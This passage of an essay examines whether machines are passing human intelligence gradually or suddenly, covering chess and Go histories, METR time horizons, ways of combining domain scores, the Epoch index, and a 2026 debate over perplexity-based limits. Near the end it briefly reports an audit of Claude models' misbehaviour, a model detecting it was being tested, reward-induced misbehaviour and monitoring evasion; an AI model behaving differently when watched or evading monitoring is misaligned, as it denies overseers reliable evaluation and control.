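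Another possibility is that brains are badly suited to chess. Poor players may be using very little of their brain's capacity, just as most people can't multiply two large numbers in their heads, although their brains do far harder calculations whenever they catch a ball. The worst human players would then be close to the worst possible players, and the wide human range in chess would be weak evidence about intelligence. AI Impacts' data fits this, since the first complete chess program, or what seems to have been the first, already played at about beginner's level. But driving relies on vision and movement, which brains handle well, and self-driving cars still spent years between the levels of the worst and best human drivers.

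Machines might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and average out within the human range. A self-driving car, for example, reacts faster than any driver but may cope badly with ice. Alexander accepted that this happens, but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often.

The last possible explanation is that the premise is wrong and people really do differ enormously. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a range almost as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, and Alexander was not sure what to believe. He also noted that a wide range is only partly reassuring, because if evolution produced such large differences in so little time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

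These histories don't refute Yudkowsky's argument about general systems, because they cover programs built for one task. Chess programs improved because people worked specifically on their chess. If a single general ability determined performance in every domain, raising it would improve a system in many domains at once, and half a century of work on chess programs would be a poor guide to how quickly that would happen.

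The time it takes to cross the human range also depends on whether one measures a single program or the whole field. Computer chess as a field took 49 years. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess starting from random moves, crossed the whole range within one training run and had a rating of nearly 3500 in 2017.

### AlphaGo as a partial jump

AlphaGo is the strongest example in these histories of a program passing the human level suddenly. Go programs had improved fairly steadily up to the level of strong amateurs, and AlphaGo then passed the best professionals within about two years. Its October 2017 version was 363 rating points stronger than its May 2017 version, a gain that would have taken chess programs more than eight years at their average pace. However, games between two versions of the same program may exaggerate the gain against other opponents.

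The difference probably comes from what limited the programs in each game. A chess program can evaluate a position fairly well by counting pieces, so it improves whenever faster hardware lets it search further ahead. Counting works badly in Go, where the value of a stone may depend on what happens forty moves later. Go programs needed a better way to evaluate positions, and neural networks provided one.

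The jump was only partial because programs had already covered most of the human range before it began. AlphaGo also took more than one step to cross the rest, since the version that played Lee Sedol in 2016 still lost a game to him. But the jump was large enough to refute the idea that progress in a domain must be slow and even. When a single obstacle holds programs back, removing it can produce as much progress in months as would ordinarily take years.

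### How smooth progress can look sudden

An abrupt change in results doesn't always mean an abrupt change in ability. Many tasks consist of a long series of steps, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the whole. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps with probability

P = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
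|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 |

A user who tried a 50-step task every few months would see almost constant failure, then mixed results, then almost constant success, though the error rate on a single step might have fallen quite steadily, from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. The last column follows from the same formula. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can complete half the time.

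Real systems can detect and correct their mistakes, which has the same effect as making fewer. A system that errs on one step in ten but corrects nine of every ten errors is in effect right on 99% of steps, so it will complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time.

Success can also look sudden because of the way people use machines. In 2018 Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog based at Princeton University, set out a simple model of this. Suppose a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W. A decision made with error rate e is then worth, on average,

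R − e(R − W)

Suppose people are wrong 8% of the time, and a machine's error rate halves every year, from 64% to 32%, 16%, 8%, 4% and then 2%. Nobody gains from using the machine in the first three years, since people still do better. In the year after it matches them, errors fall from 8% to 4%, which is half of the possible improvement. The following year adds another quarter. Over a few decades, the machine's value would look like a single step, even though its error rate fell at the same proportional pace every year.

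The model assumes that people use a machine only when it is more accurate than they are. In practice, a machine somewhat worse than a person may be worth using because it is much cheaper or because a person can correct its drafts. This spreads the benefit over a longer time and makes the step less steep. According to the blog, an improvement in one task may also make other tasks more productive, an effect the model leaves out.

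Researchers disagree on a similar point about language models. Some have reported *emergent abilities*, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Others reply that the suddenness comes from the scoring. For example, suppose a model is tested on addition problems with ten-digit answers. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 97% as it gets larger, and its errors are independent, the share of answers that are entirely right rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 74%. A tester who counts only correct answers sees an ability appear from almost nothing, even though accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

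Counting digits isn't obviously the better choice, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, nobody can settle whether a new model was a large improvement or a small one. Scores may still show which of two models is better.

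If Lewis is right, what matters about an emergent ability is whether anyone could have predicted it. A tester who had tracked accuracy per digit could have predicted that the model would start getting whole sums right. If no measure makes such a prediction possible, the change is abrupt for all practical purposes, whatever happened inside the model.

### METR's time horizon

The closest thing to a chess rating for language models comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers fit a logistic curve to the results. With t for the time a person needs and h for the horizon, such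 a curve can be written

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people used for comparison are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who already knows the project.

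METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's model o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. This pattern would be expected in multi-step tasks, because a steady proportional fall in the error rate makes the horizon double at regular intervals.

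Models also fail some tasks because they lack something the task requires, not only because of random slips. If random slips explained every failure, a model with a two-hour horizon would have about an even chance on every two-hour task. But on tasks of roughly that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon has been doubling faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Shortening the doubling time from seven months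 to 3.6 raises the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to tenfold.

Progress can speed up without a jump. Greenblatt noted that progress up to August 2025 had involved no very large jumps, although several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's. Whether there was a jump in 2026 depends partly on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest a one-off step when Anthropic released its Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. When the models that Anthropic had used internally are included, the points look like a general acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also report that a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text has improved about seven times faster since early 2026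 than before. Companies release only some of their models, so part of any jump that the public sees is due to the timing of releases.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model could do nearly everything in the old set of tasks. Harder tasks help for a while, but if horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a horizon of 27 hours will become 270 a year later, and a tester will have to pay somebody for almost seven working weeks to time one attempt.

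The human times are uncertain too, because METR averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be affected if METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should, but this has not been tested.

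Equal steps on METR's chart are not equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. For a machine, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in the 2-to-30-minute range would look like a surge on the chart.

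Most of the tasks involve software, and all of those in the original set have success criteria that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The same model can thus have a long horizon in one domain and a short one in another.

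Work that depends on judgement lags behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A count of useful designs would presumably have been zero both times and would not have shown the improvement.

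Results from real work are lower still. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam made the extrapolations using a combined index of other benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But one would expect a large gap if real tasks depend on knowledge of a project, which METR's tasks deliberately exclude.

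These lower figures weaken the case for machines suddenly passing the human level across the board in 2026. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because a system that narrowly misses an employer's standard scores zero, just like one that misses it by a lot.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the hardest recent case to classify as gradual or sudden. Before 2026, machines had very rarely settled a well-known open conjecture without people supplying most of the ideas. One exception came in 1996, when a theorem-proving program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures. A plot of these successes by year would stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply in 2026.

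Steady progress could produce that picture. A proof is an extreme case of a multi-step task because one false step is enough to ruin it. A modest fall in the error rate could therefore turn constant failure into frequent success. A machine's proof also adds little if mathematicians already know the theorem, but makes the news if nobody could prove it before. Before 2026, models had advanced through school exercises and contest problems, which looks like a passage through the human range, though a much faster one than in chess.

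Poor measurement can add to the impression of a jump. In physics, an unchanged model's scores rose steeply after Ansari and colleagues corrected the tests. A reader who saw only the scores before and after would have thought the model had improved.

I suspect that machines passed the human level in mathematics continuously but fast, taking perhaps a few years where chess took decades. A real jump like AlphaGo's is also possible. To tell the two apart, testers would need the results of successive models, including unreleased ones, on one fixed set of problems ranging from contest exercises to open conjectures. METR's method could cover only the easier problems, because nobody knows how long a person would need for a problem no one has solved.

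## Whether a whole system can be called more intelligent than people

Chess ratings and time horizons compare machines with people on one kind of task at a time. Whether a whole system can be called more intelligent than people depends on how we combine its results across many domains.

Take three systems, A, B and C, and three domains in which the best people score 100.

| | Scores in the three domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median | Lowest score |
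|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 400, 50, 20 | 157 | 74 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 600, 110, 40 | 250 | 138 | 110 | 40 |
| C | 900, 300, 120 | 440 | 319 | 300 | 120 |

The *geometric mean* of three scores is the cube root of their product. A low score reduces it much more than it reduces the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. A has already passed people by the arithmetic mean, while B is the first to pass by the median or the geometric mean. Only C passes if a system has to be better in every domain.

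Each rule suits some purposes. If the scores are money earned in three markets, only the total matters, so the arithmetic mean is the right rule. If they are three abilities that a surgeon needs in the same operation, the weakest one matters most, so B would be a dangerous surgeon. Intelligence is not clearly like either the earnings or the surgeon's abilities.

The verdict also depends on the units. Suppose the first domain is chess, and a program is rated 3520 while the best person is rated 2820. With the human score set at 100, a tester who compares the ratings gives the program 125. A tester who compares expected points, using the Elo formula, gets a ratio of 56 to 1 and gives it 5,600. If the program scores 70 in each of the other two domains, its arithmetic mean is 88 by the first method and about 1,900 by the second. Its geometric mean also goes from below 100 to above it, rising from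 85 to about 300.

The median is 70 either way, because whether it exceeds 100 depends only on how many domains the program outperforms people in. That count depends on how the tester divides up the domains. If one-minute, rapid and slow chess count as three domains, the program is ahead in three out of five, and its median is above 100.

Philosophers have the same difficulty with welfare, democracy and biodiversity, which also have several dimensions. Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that when dimensions are measured on different types of scale, no method of combining them can meet a set of conditions that all look reasonable. Hedden and Nebel think the conditions assume too strict a view of measurement, and they don't conclude that overall comparisons are meaningless.

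The answer also depends on which people the system is compared with. No individual scores 100 in all three domains, since the chess champion isn't also the best doctor. A champion who scores 100, 15 and 10 is behind system A in every domain, even though A trails the best people in two of the three. "Better than people in every domain" therefore means better than the best specialist in each one.

### Partial orders and vague boundaries

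Some comparisons need no rule for combining domains. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. In symbols, with sᵢ and hᵢ for the scores of S and H in domain i, S dominates H when

sᵢ ≥ hᵢ for every i, and sⱼ > hⱼ for some j

Mathematicians call this a *partial order* because it leaves some pairs unranked. C dominates people, while A and B neither dominate people nor fall below them in everything. C also dominates B, and B dominates A. Observers can therefore agree that the systems are improving even if they disagree about which of them has passed people.

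Being unranked is different from being tied. If A were exactly as intelligent as people, the slightest improvement would make it more intelligent, but a slightly improved A that scores 401, 51 and 21 still doesn't seem more intelligent than people. The philosopher Ruth Chang has used arguments like this to defend a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*.

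One way to extend a partial order is to consider many rules and accept only what they all agree on, as the economist Amartya Sen did for measures of inequality. Suppose people disagree about how much weight each domain deserves in an arithmetic mean. C is ahead of people whatever the weights. If the other two domains share the remaining weight equally, B is ahead unless the third domain gets more than 81%, and A is ahead only if the first domain gets more than about 18%. Only someone who cares about almost nothing except the third domain would dispute that B is ahead, but reasonable people could easily disagree about A.

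Even if everyone agreed on the domains, the point at which a system becomes more intelligent than people might be vague. Suppose there are a thousand domains and a system surpasses people in one after another. Surpassing them in one is not enough to make it more intelligent than people, and it seems that one more domain could never make the difference. Applying that reasoning 999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a system that surpasses people in every domain is still not more intelligent than they are. This is a version of the ancient *sorites* paradox, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else.

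Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine proposed that a statement using a vague word is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the word precise. Both accounts allow clear cases on either side. Deep Blue was clearly not more intelligent than people, and a system ahead in all thousand domains clearly would be. Someone may be right that machines have passed people without knowing which day it happened, just as we can know that a child has become an adult without knowing the day.

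### Three senses of "incrementally"

The claim that machines are surpassing human intelligence incrementally could mean that machines are ahead in more and more domains, that their lead in some domains is growing, or that some overall index is rising. All three happen from A to B to C. The number of domains where machines are ahead goes from one to two to three, the score in the first domain goes from 400 to 900, and every average rises.

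They can also give conflicting results. If A's score in the first domain rose from 400 to 4,000 and nothing else changed, its geometric mean would rise from 74 to 159. A would then rank above people on the index, but it would still be behind them in the same two domains. A system that scored 150, 110 and 20 would be ahead of people in two domains, but its geometric mean would be 69, lower than either of A's.

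Machines have extended their lead over people in chess since 2006, but this doesn't show how soon they will pass people in another domain. The number of domains in which machines have passed people can only rise in whole steps, however smooth the underlying progress. A claim that machines are gaining on people "by degrees" is hard to test until the speaker says whether the lead within a domain or the number of domains is supposed to increase.

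### Bostrom and Kelly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to requiring dominance, though "virtually" allows a few exceptions. A chess program certainly doesn't qualify, and C might not either, because "greatly" adds a margin and C scores 120 in its weakest domain.

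Bostrom has a good reply to the obvious objection that whoever lists the domains of interest decides the verdict. His definition describes a clear case rather than a boundary, and a system that is far ahead in nearly everything will qualify on almost any list. But the definition is little help with systems like B. A system could transform science or warfare while still being weak in several domains, and someone waiting for it to meet Bostrom's definition would react too late.

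Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic. Kelly criticised Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a single line running from small animals to geniuses and beyond.

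Because intelligence has many dimensions, some comparisons have no answer, but others do. C is ahead of people even without a single scale to rank them on. Most people would also readily say that humans are more intelligent than squirrels, even if squirrels are better at finding buried acorns. The ordinary meaning of "intelligent" therefore seems to allow a few exceptions, much as Bostrom's definition does.

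Kelly also made a prediction that is harder to dismiss. He said that machines taken together will exceed us in many dimensions, but no single machine will do everything we do better, just as no industrial machine beats an average person at every physical task. His reason is that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose machine will always lose to specialised ones. That may be true, but a general system could lose to a chess program at chess and to a weather model at forecasting and still beat every person at both. It could also run the chess program itself.

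Whether any machine will do this is an empirical question. The 2026 results on real work support Kelly for now, since no model met an employer's standard. Kelly's claim that there was no evidence of AI performance doubling at regular intervals is now harder to defend, because METR's time horizon has doubled that way for years.

### Adaptability as the standard

More recently, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) proposed judging a system by what it can learn instead of what it can do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer plays far better. They say we think of ourselves as general because we can't see our own blind spots.

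They object to most definitions of *artificial general intelligence*, the usual name for a machine that can do whatever people can. OpenAI defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which they say nobody could test without an ever-growing set of benchmarks. They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* instead, a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

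Hassabis objected, and Elon Musk agreed, that this confuses general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both can be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without those limits.

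Testing adaptability has an advantage over testing a fixed list of skills, because developers can train a system on any known list, while a new task tests whether it can learn. But the proposal still has the problem of combining domains, since "any task people can do" applies the every-domain rule to learning. If a system learned accounting in an hour but never learned to calm a frightened patient, someone would still have to decide whether it was more intelligent than people overall.

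Speed of learning has no single unit either, so whether a system learns faster than people can depend on whether we count hours or games. AlphaZero learned chess in about nine hours, far less time than any human champion needed, but it played about 44 million games in that time, far more than any champion plays in a lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, although its definition determines which tasks beyond human ability count.

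Their case for specialists relies partly on the *No Free Lunch* theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But most possible problems have no pattern, and nobody wants them solved. The tasks people care about share much of their structure, so the theorem doesn't rule out a broad system that learns all of them faster than people do.

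### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers and researchers do combine results from different domains, and the best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index. They do this partly because a single benchmark can't distinguish between models that all fail it or all pass it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% on the MMLU exam, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. GPT-4.1 then reached only 90.2%, and errors in the questions put the practical limit at about 93%.

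The index uses *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula has the same shape as Elo's, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this allows comparisons between models that have not been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 50% on a hard one. A third model, Z, scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, the formula puts Z about two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard one is three units harder. X is one unit above the easy benchmark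 and Y is level with the hard one, so Y is two units ahead of X despite its lower score.

Epoch fixed its scale without reference to people, by assigning 130 to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 140, or than any person, even though the scores look like IQs. Small gaps between models may not mean much either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 and GPT-5.2 152.0, but their confidence intervals, roughly 152 to 158 and 149 to 157, mostly overlap.

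Testers could put people on the index by having them take the benchmarks, but the result would be hard to interpret because the method assumes that one number explains a test-taker's scores on everything. That assumption works fairly well for language models, which learn in similar ways and tend to improve at many things together. An average adult can solve puzzles and read a cluttered photograph better than many models, but would score close to zero on graduate physics. Their place on the index would depend mostly on how many physics tests the index included. A rising index is good evidence that models are improving across many benchmarks, but it has no point where they pass people.

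### Limits based on log-perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what a model can do comes from learning to predict text, and that perplexity, which measures how well it predicts, is therefore a measure of general intelligence that doesn't depend on anyone's list of tasks. Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, by some concrete standard.

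*Log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, is easy to calculate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and notes the probability it gives to "chocolate". Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i, then over N tokens

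log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Raising e to the negative of the score gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the predictor assigned to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
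| about 0.76 | the first groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | further transformative abilities, not yet known | 50% to 51% |

The figures come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. An unreleased OpenAI model has already reached 0.732. If the recent pace continued, a successor would reach 0.70 in two or three months.

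The table doesn't show the human level, and log-perplexity would be a poor way to define it. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in ordinary text and found that they did worse than even a small model in the GPT-3 family. By this measure, machines passed people years before anyone seriously called them more intelligent.

OpenAI's wider proposal is awkward because perplexity has no fixed relation to human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't give a first limit or name anyone to check it. A limit on log-perplexity could still be useful, but developers would have to agree on where to set it.

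### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The numbers below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which includes so many private benchmarks that its scores can't be compared with Epoch's own, according to a reference page called *Epoch AI*.

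| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

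Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that the two companies use different test data and that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. These differences, rather than Claude predicting text three times as well, explain why its figures are lower than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 900 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,500 has a log-perplexity of 0.60. Testers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a text.

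Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At the same log-perplexity, corrected for tokens, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, while the best of these models, whatever their perplexity, gained 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that they do, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

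The two measures also differ on when progress was fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in log-perplexity although almost three years separate them. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but the Epoch index did not speed up to match. Someone who relied on loss would therefore conclude that OpenAI's models hardly improved before 2026, even though the index rose steadily throughout. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

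Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse. As an extreme example, Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks an index of finished models is harder to manipulate this way, because a company could lower its score only by selling a worse product or lying. Manheim accepts that a company could sabotage its loss, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate.

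The deepest disagreement is about which kind of progress is more dangerous. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Kaplan cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, but calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Kaplan concedes that a better pretrained model can do more without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor, but expects monitoring models to improve too.

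Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it seems from their argument. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but also use an index of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. They still have to agree on which of these measurements would stop a company from training its next model.

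### Definitions in law

Legislators have mostly avoided comparing AI systems with people. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify the most advanced models by the computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This is simple to check, but 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold, often far below it. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world at the time.

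Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine, which warned in a headline that it "Would Criminalize Today's AI". With a list of traits, a court would not have to decide whether a system surpasses people overall, but the list may also cover systems that are behind people in most domains.

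## How machine ability is recognised, denied and overstated

People sometimes change their standard for intelligence after a machine has met it, a pattern researchers call the *AI effect*. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop counting the solution as evidence of intelligence. Other fields absorb the successful programs, and AI researchers are left with the problems they haven't solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as "just computation".

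The best-known version is in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said his original remark was that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If that were a definition, no machine could ever be intelligent.

### Fair and unfair changes of standard

People are sometimes right to drop a standard for machine intelligence. Hofstadter predicted in his book that no program built only for chess would beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue then beat the world champion, though it could only play chess. People who had agreed with Hofstadter learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought, so they had good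 reason to stop treating skill at chess as a sign of it.

Other reasons for denying machine ability are weaker. The psychologist Benoît Monin recalls that people dismissed each advance as only mimicry and pattern matching, although people also learn by imitation (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). An objection that applies equally to people can't explain why a machine doesn't count as intelligent. Brooks's "just computation" objection has the same weakness, because a full account of the brain would presumably describe a mechanism too.

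To tell the two apart, one can check whether anyone stated the standard before a machine met it. Many people who were unimpressed by Deep Blue had never said that chess required intelligence, so they hadn't changed their minds. If someone did state the standard, one can then check why they dropped it. A good reason is that the machine lacked something people had expected to come with the ability. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. The objection is also more credible if critics raised it before the machine succeeded.

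### Experiments on the AI effect

Monin and Erik Santoro tested whether news about AI changes what people value in themselves. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI shares to some degree, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour or feeling love. In a survey of 200 people, most agreed with this division. About 800 others then read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

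People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin published these results in 2023, from five studies with 5,111 participants in total.

These results support only part of the usual story. Participants didn't downgrade logic and the other shared attributes, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. They also rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can reasonably think that love matters more to being human and still think that chess requires thought. Neither Simmons nor the psychologists' own summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives the size of the shift, and it may be too small to matter outside an experiment. The participants read about AI before ChatGPT became widely known, and people who use such tools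 every day may react differently.

Related experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* point partly the other way. When a machine showed social and emotional abilities, people attributed a more humanlike mind to it and then judged actual people to be less human. When the machine had abilities that people can't have, the experimenters found a contrast effect instead. The reaction seems to depend on which abilities the machine displays.

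### The Turing test

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is the most famous attempt to state a standard in advance. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers now use, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

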